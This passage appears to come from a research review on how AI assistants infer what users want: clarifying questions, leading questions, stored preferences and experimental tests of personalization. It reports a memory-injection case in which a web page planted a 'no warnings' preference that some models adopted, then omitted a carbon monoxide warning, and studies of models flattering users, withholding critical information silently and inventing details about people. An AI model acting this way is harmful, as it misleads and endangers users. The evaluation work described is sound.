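The rule can also work against people who communicate slowly. Someone who spells one character a minute needs seven minutes to answer "dentist", so under the rule the assistant should guess, because 2 is less than 7. People with the weakest signals would get the most guesses, although wrong guesses may also be harder for them to correct. The assistant could ask a yes/no question, which is quicker to answer but can more easily suggest its own answer.

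Stating an assumption is a reasonable compromise when the user will probably read it in time to undo a mistake, but a poor one for a payment or a sent message.

### When the user has no answer yet

The rule above assumes that the user can answer. If the question settles the matter only with probability r, the assistant should ask when r × (1 − p) × L > c. In the appointment example, this means it should ask only if r is more than 0.5.

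For a preference the user has not formed yet, r can be close to zero. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of a new hiker who can't say which boot width they want because they don't know that boots come in different widths. The researchers distinguish preferences that people can simply state, such as a price limit, from those they form only after seeing examples or hearing a technical explanation.

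In a test of this distinction with 25 people choosing a sweater, everyone asked for examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Afterwards, they could state a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation.

The researchers then built CoShop, a test in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns and recommends five items, one of which the shopper picks. GPT-5.2 led the shopper to the right item 57.0% of the time when the shopper could answer every question, and 27.7% of the time when the shopper needed an example or an explanation before expressing some preferences. None of the five models tested regularly explained technical features, and a fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm what they had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of example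 items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

Agents can evidently help people work out what they want, but CoShop makes this look safer than it is. Each simulated shopper has a target item, taken from a real person's history, and always forms preferences that fit that item. A real shopper who is shown three thick wool sweaters might decide they like thick wool.

### How a question can supply the answer

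The assistant that has to cancel a Friday appointment could ask, "You mean the dentist, don't you?", showing the user what answer it expects. It could also make the dentist the default by saying, "I'll cancel the dentist unless you tell me otherwise." Even a plainer question, "Shall I cancel the dentist?", invites agreement from people who are in a hurry or don't want to be difficult.

Suppose that 95% of the people who mean the dentist say "yes" to that last question, and so do 60% of those who mean the haircut. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so a "yes" raises the odds of the dentist from 4 to only about 6.3, a probability of 86%. If the assistant accepts the "yes" as final, it will be wrong about one time in seven. If it asks "The dentist or the haircut?" and people give the answer they mean 95% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and an answer of "the dentist"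 is right nearly 99% of the time.

A default can make the user's answer worthless if the assistant records silence as consent. If most people don't see the message in time, they are about equally likely to stay silent whichever appointment they meant, so their silence provides almost no evidence of which one they wanted.

The percentages in this example are invented, and the agent studies above do not show how large such effects are in practice. The simulated user in Pu and colleagues' experiment answered from the original task, so a leading question was unlikely to sway it. However, a language model that reviewed the agents' questions found that many combined several questions in one. A user who says "yes" to "Shall I cancel the dentist and move the haircut to Monday?" may have agreed to only half of it.

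An assistant can ask more neutrally by listing both appointments in random order, recommending neither, and adding "something else" as an option. Designers can check whether the order affects what people choose, which would mean that the question is supplying part of the answer. For a serious decision, the assistant can ask both ways, as clinicians can with patients who answer only "yes" or "no". None of this helps someone whose real wish isn't listed, unless they can state it in their own words.

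### Showing people the inferences

An assistant can also show users what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between films. Each person made 20 choices. In two of the three groups, a system displayed three inferences after each choice, for example that the person loves emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The researchers then measured how much these corrections helped a model predict the same person's other choices:

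| Task | Keep or remove | Change on a scale |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | +4.5 points | +2.3 points |
| Films | −0.7 points (no reliable effect) | +2.6 points |

The corrections helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, which is when it has most need of them.

The keep-or-remove result for films suggests caution about relying on people's agreement. Participants' corrections did not improve the predictions, yet participants clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used those corrections and rated its predictions as more accurate. People may like a description partly because they have just approved its contents. The comparison is not exact, because participants judged summaries made with the model's original settings, and the researchers later adjusted those settings to measure accuracy.

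The system also preselected a level on the scale, which the participant could change. Without a group that started from a blank scale, nobody can tell how many people kept the level because it was right and how many kept it because it was already selected. Removing a wrong inference can also take more effort than leaving it in place, as with suggested sentences in communication aids.

### Training assistants to ask better questions

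*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* reports a way to teach a model which questions to ask. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and had a small model, Qwen3-8B, question a simulated user who knew the full description. They rewarded the model for the share of hidden details it recovered in its final description.

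When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, the share of details it recovered rose from 27.7% before training to 78.2% after. When it had to guess from the request alone, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from the answers to its questions and not from better guessing.

They then tested the models with 76 people, who each tried to get the assistant to recreate six photographs and could stop answering whenever they liked. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per photograph with the trained model and 4.9 with the untrained one. The trained model also produced closer recreations, and its rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. Its questions were longer, though, so people read and wrote more words in total.

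Training also seems to have reduced the number of yes/no questions, which should give people fewer chances to simply agree. But it did not teach the model to recognize when it had enough information. When the simulated tests let the trained model decide when to stop, it usually stopped too soon and recovered 7 to 13 points less.

The photograph task resembles a message-passing test, so it is good evidence that information passed from the person to the result. But the participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always had an answer to give. Someone deciding how to decorate a bedroom has no such picture to look at.

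### Preferences that outlive the request

Many assistants save notes about their users to avoid asking the same thing twice. An assistant can then use a saved note to answer questions that the user was never asked. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday questions and varied only what the assistant remembered about the person.

With only the relevant facts in memory, 4–16% of answers left out something critical. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" raised this from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, and from 4% to 14% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Of the answers with a critical omission, 78–96% gave the user no indication that anything was missing. People who ask for short answers presumably still want safety warnings, but a brief note doesn't include that exception.

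Twenty of the questions depended on the user's own priorities, such as which type of life insurance to buy. With neutral memory, the models almost always laid out the trade-off. With the preference for short answers in memory, Gemini simply picked an option in 38% of answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 33%, though neither had any new information about the user's priorities.

The preference can even come from someone other than the user. Cahyono had the models summarize a web page with a line telling AI assistants about a user who wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's own preference every time. When answers then depended on personal priorities, Gemini chose for the user 80% of the time and DeepSeek 95%. In one of Gemini's later conversations, a user with an attached garage asked where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. Gemini answered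 only "Under an eave or awning" and did not mention carbon monoxide. The planted line did not change the answers of GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5.

Cahyono compared two remedies in a harder test, where the notes described an anxious user who liked brevity and the user also asked for a simple answer. The first remedy told the model never to leave out critical information and to mention any other omissions. This eliminated nearly all the unmentioned omissions, but much of the content was still missing. Gemini's rate of missing something critical fell only from 68% to 58%. The second remedy had the model list the essential points before it saw the notes, then write a simple answer that included those points. This reduced Gemini's rate to 44% and DeepSeek's from 47% to 19%. It also cut the share of answers in which DeepSeek decided for the user from 60% to 15%.

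Language models wrote and checked the scenarios, and the only human reviewer was the author, who is not an expert in their subjects. The harm to real users is also unknown. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, 20–23% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, regardless of what was in memory. A capable model can fill in a missing warning from its own knowledge, which many people could not do.

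Cahyono recommends that assistants record where each preference came from and show it to the user. A record such as "asked for a two-line summary of a news article" would be much harder to misapply to a question about generators than "prefers short answers".

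## Testing whether an AI system read the person

If an assistant records where each preference came from, users can check its notes one by one. A developer who wants to know whether the system reads its users at all needs an experiment. Researchers have published versions of most of the necessary steps, usually to study personalization. Combining them into a single test of inferred wishes is an extension of their work, not an established protocol:

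| Step | What published work already does | What the extension adds |
|---|---|---|
| Record the person's answer where the system cannot see it | Standard in studies of digital twins | Recording it before the person sees any output |
| Run the system with the person's signal, another person's signal and no signal | Several studies of personalization do this | Pairing people who want different things and scoring the output against both |
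| Plant a false expectation | Studies of stereotypes and false claims do this | Applying it to wishes |
| Score people who depart from the common answer separately | Some studies of digital twins do this | Comparing own and swapped signals within that group |
| Allow "cannot tell" and score it | At least one digital twin hands uncertain questions back to the person | Checking that "cannot tell" becomes more common when the signal is missing |

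### Choosing whose signal to swap in

The result of a swap depends heavily on who the other person is. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, trained an add-on for a language model that sorts news articles into 15 categories with the help of each user's earlier articles. They then changed only the history:

| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
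| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None | 74.5% |
| None, in a separate model trained without histories | 77.1% |

The user's own history seems to give the model a 10-point advantage over a random user's, but the swap also misleads the model about the topic, because a random user writes about other subjects. Six category labels with no article text reproduced 86% of that advantage. It fell to 0.9 points when Romanova and colleagues compared the user's history with an artificial one built from other users' articles in the same categories.

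Testing a model by removing the user's history can also mislead. With the user's own history, the model scored 4.8 points higher than the same model without one, but only 2.3 points higher than the model that had learned to work without histories. The 4.8-point gap may partly reflect the unfamiliar input, as with decoders that receive random numbers.

Other studies have found that swapping in another user's profile lowers performance, though perhaps only slightly. *PRIME* (2025) reports that every measure of performance fell when the researchers replaced a user's profile with someone else's. In *Less Is Personal*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) scored a system's output on six tasks, with the score using the user's own records set to 100. The output scored 99.1 with other users' records on matching subjects and 98.0 with a complete swap of profiles.

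A tester can also change a single fact. *HabitusMem* (2026) uses pairs of constructed histories that differ in one element, such as whether someone bought jasmine tea for themselves or as a gift, and keeps the question and the four possible answers the same. With real people, a tester could pair two who want different things, much as a message-passing test uses mismatched pictures. If replacing the first person's signal with the second's changes the output to what the second person wants, the signal determined the output.

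An output can depend on the signal without interpreting it well. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models messages designed to invite agreement, many of which called for correction. Putting the user's own profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, so the models were using the profiles, but partly to tell people what they seemed to want to hear.

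### Whether a two-point gap is real

In an invented example, an assistant reads people's messages and predicts what they want. Two hundred people each answer one question in private by choosing from four options. The assistant predicts the person's answer correctly 78% of the time when it reads their own messages, 76% when it reads a stranger's and 75% when it reads none.

The assistant answered 78% of the 200 questions correctly when given the person's own messages and 76% when given a stranger's, so it could have guessed most of those answers anyway. The difference is four answers, and the percentages don't show how often the two runs gave different answers, which is needed to judge whether the gain is more than chance.

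A paired test looks only at the questions that the assistant got right with one signal and wrong with the other. Suppose 14 were right only with the person's own messages and 10 only with the stranger's. If the two signals were equally useful, each of these 24 questions would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would happen 54% of the time. Other splits produce the same four-question gap:

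| Right only with own signal | Right only with stranger's signal | How often chance gives a split at least this uneven | Questions needed to confirm a true 2-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 12.5% | About 400 |
| 6 | 2 | 29% | About 800 |
| 14 | 10 | 54% | About 2,400 |
| 34 | 30 | 71% | About 6,300 |

The last column gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points at the usual 5% threshold, if the runs kept disagreeing at the same rate. In a test of 200 questions, a gap of four questions cannot pass that threshold even in the most favourable case. The developer does not yet have good evidence either way on whether the assistant reads anyone.

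Here each person answered only one question. If 20 people had answered ten each, the developer would have to account for the fact that one person's answers tend to be similar. Retraining the system between runs would add more noise. When Romanova and colleagues trained one version of their model twice with the same settings, its accuracy differed by one point.

### People who depart from the common answer

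An overall score can also hide real reading. Suppose that 150 of the 200 people chose the most common answer to their question, and that the assistant always gives that answer when it has no messages to go on:

| People | Right with own signal | Right with stranger's signal | Right with no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 who gave the common answer | 141 | 146 | 150 |
| 50 who did not | 15 | 6 | 0 |
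| All 200 | 156 | 152 | 150 |

The overall accuracies are the same as before, but among the 50 unusual people, the assistant was right 30% of the time with their own messages and 12% with a stranger's. If it was right about 12 people only with their own messages and about three only with the stranger's, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3.5% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the assistant read the person, though it still got 35 of the 50 wrong even with their own messages.

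The developer has to plan this comparison in advance, because someone who tries enough subgroups will eventually find a gap by chance. The developer also has to report the results for both groups, because an assistant could do better with unusual people just by giving unusual answers more often, and do worse with everyone else.

Suchecki and Florès (2026) show in *Answering the persona, not the person* why unusual people need a separate score. They gave two models the profiles of 14,000 real respondents to the European Social Survey and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with what those people had said. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer for that profile, but at only 0.28 with the actual person's answer. The real people's answers correlated at only 0.44 with the typical answer, so the model's answers were more typical of each profile than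 the people's were. GPT-5-mini showed the same pattern.

Running the model again does not recover the individual differences missing from its answers. In Suchecki and Florès' repeated runs, the model's answers showed only 12% as much variation as real people's answers showed beyond what their profiles could explain.

### Planting a false expectation

To see what the assistant does when its expectations conflict with what the person wants, the developer could add a false note about the person's preference to the assistant's instructions. The note should name an option that is neither the person's choice nor the common answer, so that the result shows which of the three the assistant followed.

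Suppose the assistant gave the planted answer 10 times out of 200 before it saw the notes and 90 times afterwards, while its correct answers fell from 156 to 92. The notes clearly changed the output, but some of that change may be reasonable. If a person's messages don't address the question, a note is the best evidence available, and the assistant goes wrong only if it presents the note's claim as the person's own answer. But if the person has plainly said what they want, an assistant that follows the note is ignoring what they said. The developer should therefore score the assistant's answers to clear and unclear messages separately.

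In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated users whose questions conflicted with stereotypes about their stated gender. A user might say he was a man and then ask about hobbies that people associate with women, such as clothing design. All three models sometimes made assumptions about gender that contradicted what the user had said. They were small models from 2024, so current ones may do better, but the same test would work just as well if users stated their wishes instead of their gender.

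Some answers are more plausible than others, regardless of who suggests them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) controls for this by having a user and another source each endorse a different wrong answer, then swapping the answers and repeating the prompt. If the model follows the same party both times, the plausibility of the answers cannot explain its choices.

A planted preference can also affect whether a system leaves a decision to the user. It did so with Gemini, DeepSeek and GLM in Cahyono's tests. GLM made the decision itself in 38% of answers with the planted preference, compared with 10% with a stored preference for short answers. The planted preference had the same kind of effect when it came from an email, a search result or a document.

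### Scoring "cannot tell"

A test that requires an answer to every question rewards guessing. Suppose the developer instead gives one point for a right answer, nothing for "cannot tell" and minus three for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than "cannot tell" only when the assistant has more than a 75% chance of being right, because at exactly 75% the expected score is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.

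Under this rule, the assistant in the example scores 156 − 3 × 44 = 24 if it answers everything. Always giving the common answer scores 150 − 3 × 50 = 0. If the assistant answered only 120 questions and got 108 of them right, it would score 108 − 3 × 12 = 72. The penalty for a wrong answer should depend on the stakes.

But an assistant can be confident without having read the person, like the device that always answers "yes". The developer should therefore instruct it to say "cannot tell" whenever the person's own signal does not settle the question. To check that it follows this instruction, the developer can remove the signal and see whether it says "cannot tell" nearly every time.

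*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a digital twin that answered survey questions only when its confidence reached 75%. It answered 51.1% of them, with an average error of about one point on a seven-point scale, and left the rest to the person. Its confidence was the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, so the twin could reach the threshold on a question that most people answer alike, however little information it had about the individual.

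Models often add details they weren't given about a person when they have no incentive to hold back. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented people and asked for things like a gift idea or a description of the person's flat. Between 35% and 49% of the models' claims about the person had no adequate support in the facts. The share was 27% for gifts and 58% for the flat, which is almost impossible to describe from three facts without inventing details.

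A developer also cannot choose the safest model by asking each one how much it made up. Qwen3-8B classified 13% of its own claims as unsupported, while the judge, another language model, classified 49% of them that way. Kimi-K2.5 reported 58%, and the judge found 43%. A model's self-assessments were more useful for finding its own weaker answers, so a developer might use them to decide which claims to check first.

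### Answers that arrive by another route

*Leakage* occurs when the system gets the answer by a route the test was not meant to include. The person may have mentioned the answer in the messages, the survey may have been in the model's training data, or the test software may pass the model an account name it recognizes.

These leaks distort the swap's results in opposite directions. When the person's own messages contain the answer, swapping them removes it, which makes the assistant look better at inference than it is. An answer that comes with the account name is still there after the swap, so the person's messages appear to add less than they do.

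A model can also use a history only to identify the user. Romanova and colleagues trained some models by replacing each user's history with that of a similar user, keeping the same pairing throughout. These models were right 78.9% of the time, almost as often as models trained on users' own histories, but their accuracy fell to 76.1% when they received the users' real histories. They may have learned to recognize which user each history stood for, though they may also have adapted to the kind of material the other users wrote.

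Testing on people who were not in the training data removes this shortcut. When Romanova and colleagues divided users into two groups and trained on one at a time, using a user's own history scored 3.2 points higher than using a similar user's for people in the training data. For new people the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2, so it could easily be zero. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) tests 30 new respondents on 20 new products, which also prevents a model from relying on what it learned about a product.

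### Measuring the user's share of a text

Multiple-choice questions suit this test because each answer is either right or wrong. For a letter or a speech, a developer might want to know how much came from the user. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure based on surprise:

human contribution = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

Here y is the finished text and x is the user's prompt. I(y) is how surprising the text would be if the model had no prompt, and I(y|x) is how surprising it is given the prompt. If the model would produce a sentence once in a million attempts without the prompt and once in a thousand with it, the surprise falls from about 20 bits to 10, so the user's contribution is 50%.

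In real chat logs, Xie and colleagues' measure of how much a text owes to the user gave 92.86% for one request to edit a text and 16.14% for one piece of creative writing. Human judges agreed with the measure about which of two texts owed more to the user in 96% of 1,500 pairs. The test excluded pairs with similar scores, so agreement would probably be lower for closer pairs. Xie and colleagues also devised a way to estimate the smallest user contribution that could explain a text when nobody has kept the prompt.

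A text can score high even if it doesn't say what the user wanted. If a patient types "no operation" and an aid writes "I want the operation", the patient's words made that sentence much more likely, so the patient gets credit for a message that reverses their wish. The measure also assumes that the prompt came from the user, so a facilitator's typing would count as the disabled person's contribution. Xie and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of creativity or a ruling on authorship.

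### From facts to wishes

Questions with known answers can show that a patient's "yes" and "no" are being read correctly. Facts are a riskier test of an AI system, because the system may find a fact stated in the signal but have to infer what the person wants. An assistant with access to a woman's email could correctly report her sister's name, job and address without knowing whether she wants her sister at the wedding.

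Success at one kind of inference may not carry over even to a similar task. Romanova and colleagues took a method that had worked for news categories and used it on four other tasks, including predicting product ratings and writing headlines. They found almost no difference between using a user's own history and a random one. Those histories may have held little useful information, or the method may have failed to extract it.

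The developer should therefore validate the assistant on the kinds of wishes it will have to infer. For instance, people could privately choose between real rewards, and the assistant could then predict their choices. This works for small purchases, but few people can make a trial decision about ending treatment or leaving a partner.

The private record also has to come before the prediction, because a prediction can change the choice. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people chose between taking one box and taking two over five rounds, and an AI predicted the same choice in every round, whatever they did. When it kept predicting two boxes, fewer people took one, so its accuracy rose even though its predictions weren't based on anything about them. Repeatedly predicting one box did not change people's choices.

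People may not object to this kind of influence. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that an AI's advice moved people's rankings closer to the AI's own when the advice drew on their personal context. The participants said they felt more influenced, but the researchers detected no change in how they rated the AI.

### Wishes that form in the asking

Everything so far assumes the person already has an answer for the tester to record. But many psychologists and economists think people often construct their preferences when asked for them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. People often come to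 like an option more after choosing it, particularly if their original preference was weak.

Asking people to privately record what they want may itself produce the answer they record. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people work out preferences from reasons and values, and that this sometimes doesn't produce a ranking. Someone deciding whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich dictatorship may find neither option better, without finding them equally good. If a test requires one answer, the person will give one, but whether or not the assistant matches it, the result doesn't show that the assistant found a wish the person had before being asked.

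Asking a question again later cannot settle whether the first asking created the answer. If a woman still says a month later that she wants to stay in her own home, that is some evidence that the first question did not create the wish on the spot. But she may remember her earlier answer and want to be consistent, or the first conversation may have created a wish that lasted. A changed answer is just as ambiguous, since people can sincerely change their minds.

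Another reply is to have the tester explain the options, give the person time to reflect and ask whether they stand by their answer. This may be the best standard for a serious decision, because it gives people a chance to reject a hasty answer. It still does not prove that the person had the wish before, since thinking about reasons is one of the ways people form preferences. The tester's choice of explanations can also affect the answer, and even after reflection a person may endorse a wish that the assistant suggested.

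Getting the same answer to different wordings of a question rules out some framing effects. If someone chooses the same treatment whether the doctor describes survival or deaths, that difference in wording did not decide the choice. But every version might still share a slant, such as leaving out the option of no treatment. If the answers differ, the tester knows that the wording mattered but not which answer to trust.

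Testers can measure the assistant's influence more directly by randomly assigning people to receive one of two opposite suggestions or none, and later asking everyone what they want. If people tend to endorse whichever suggestion they received, their agreement is poor evidence that the assistant had read them. If all three groups give a similar mix of answers, the suggestions probably did not create the wishes people reported, although something else may have.
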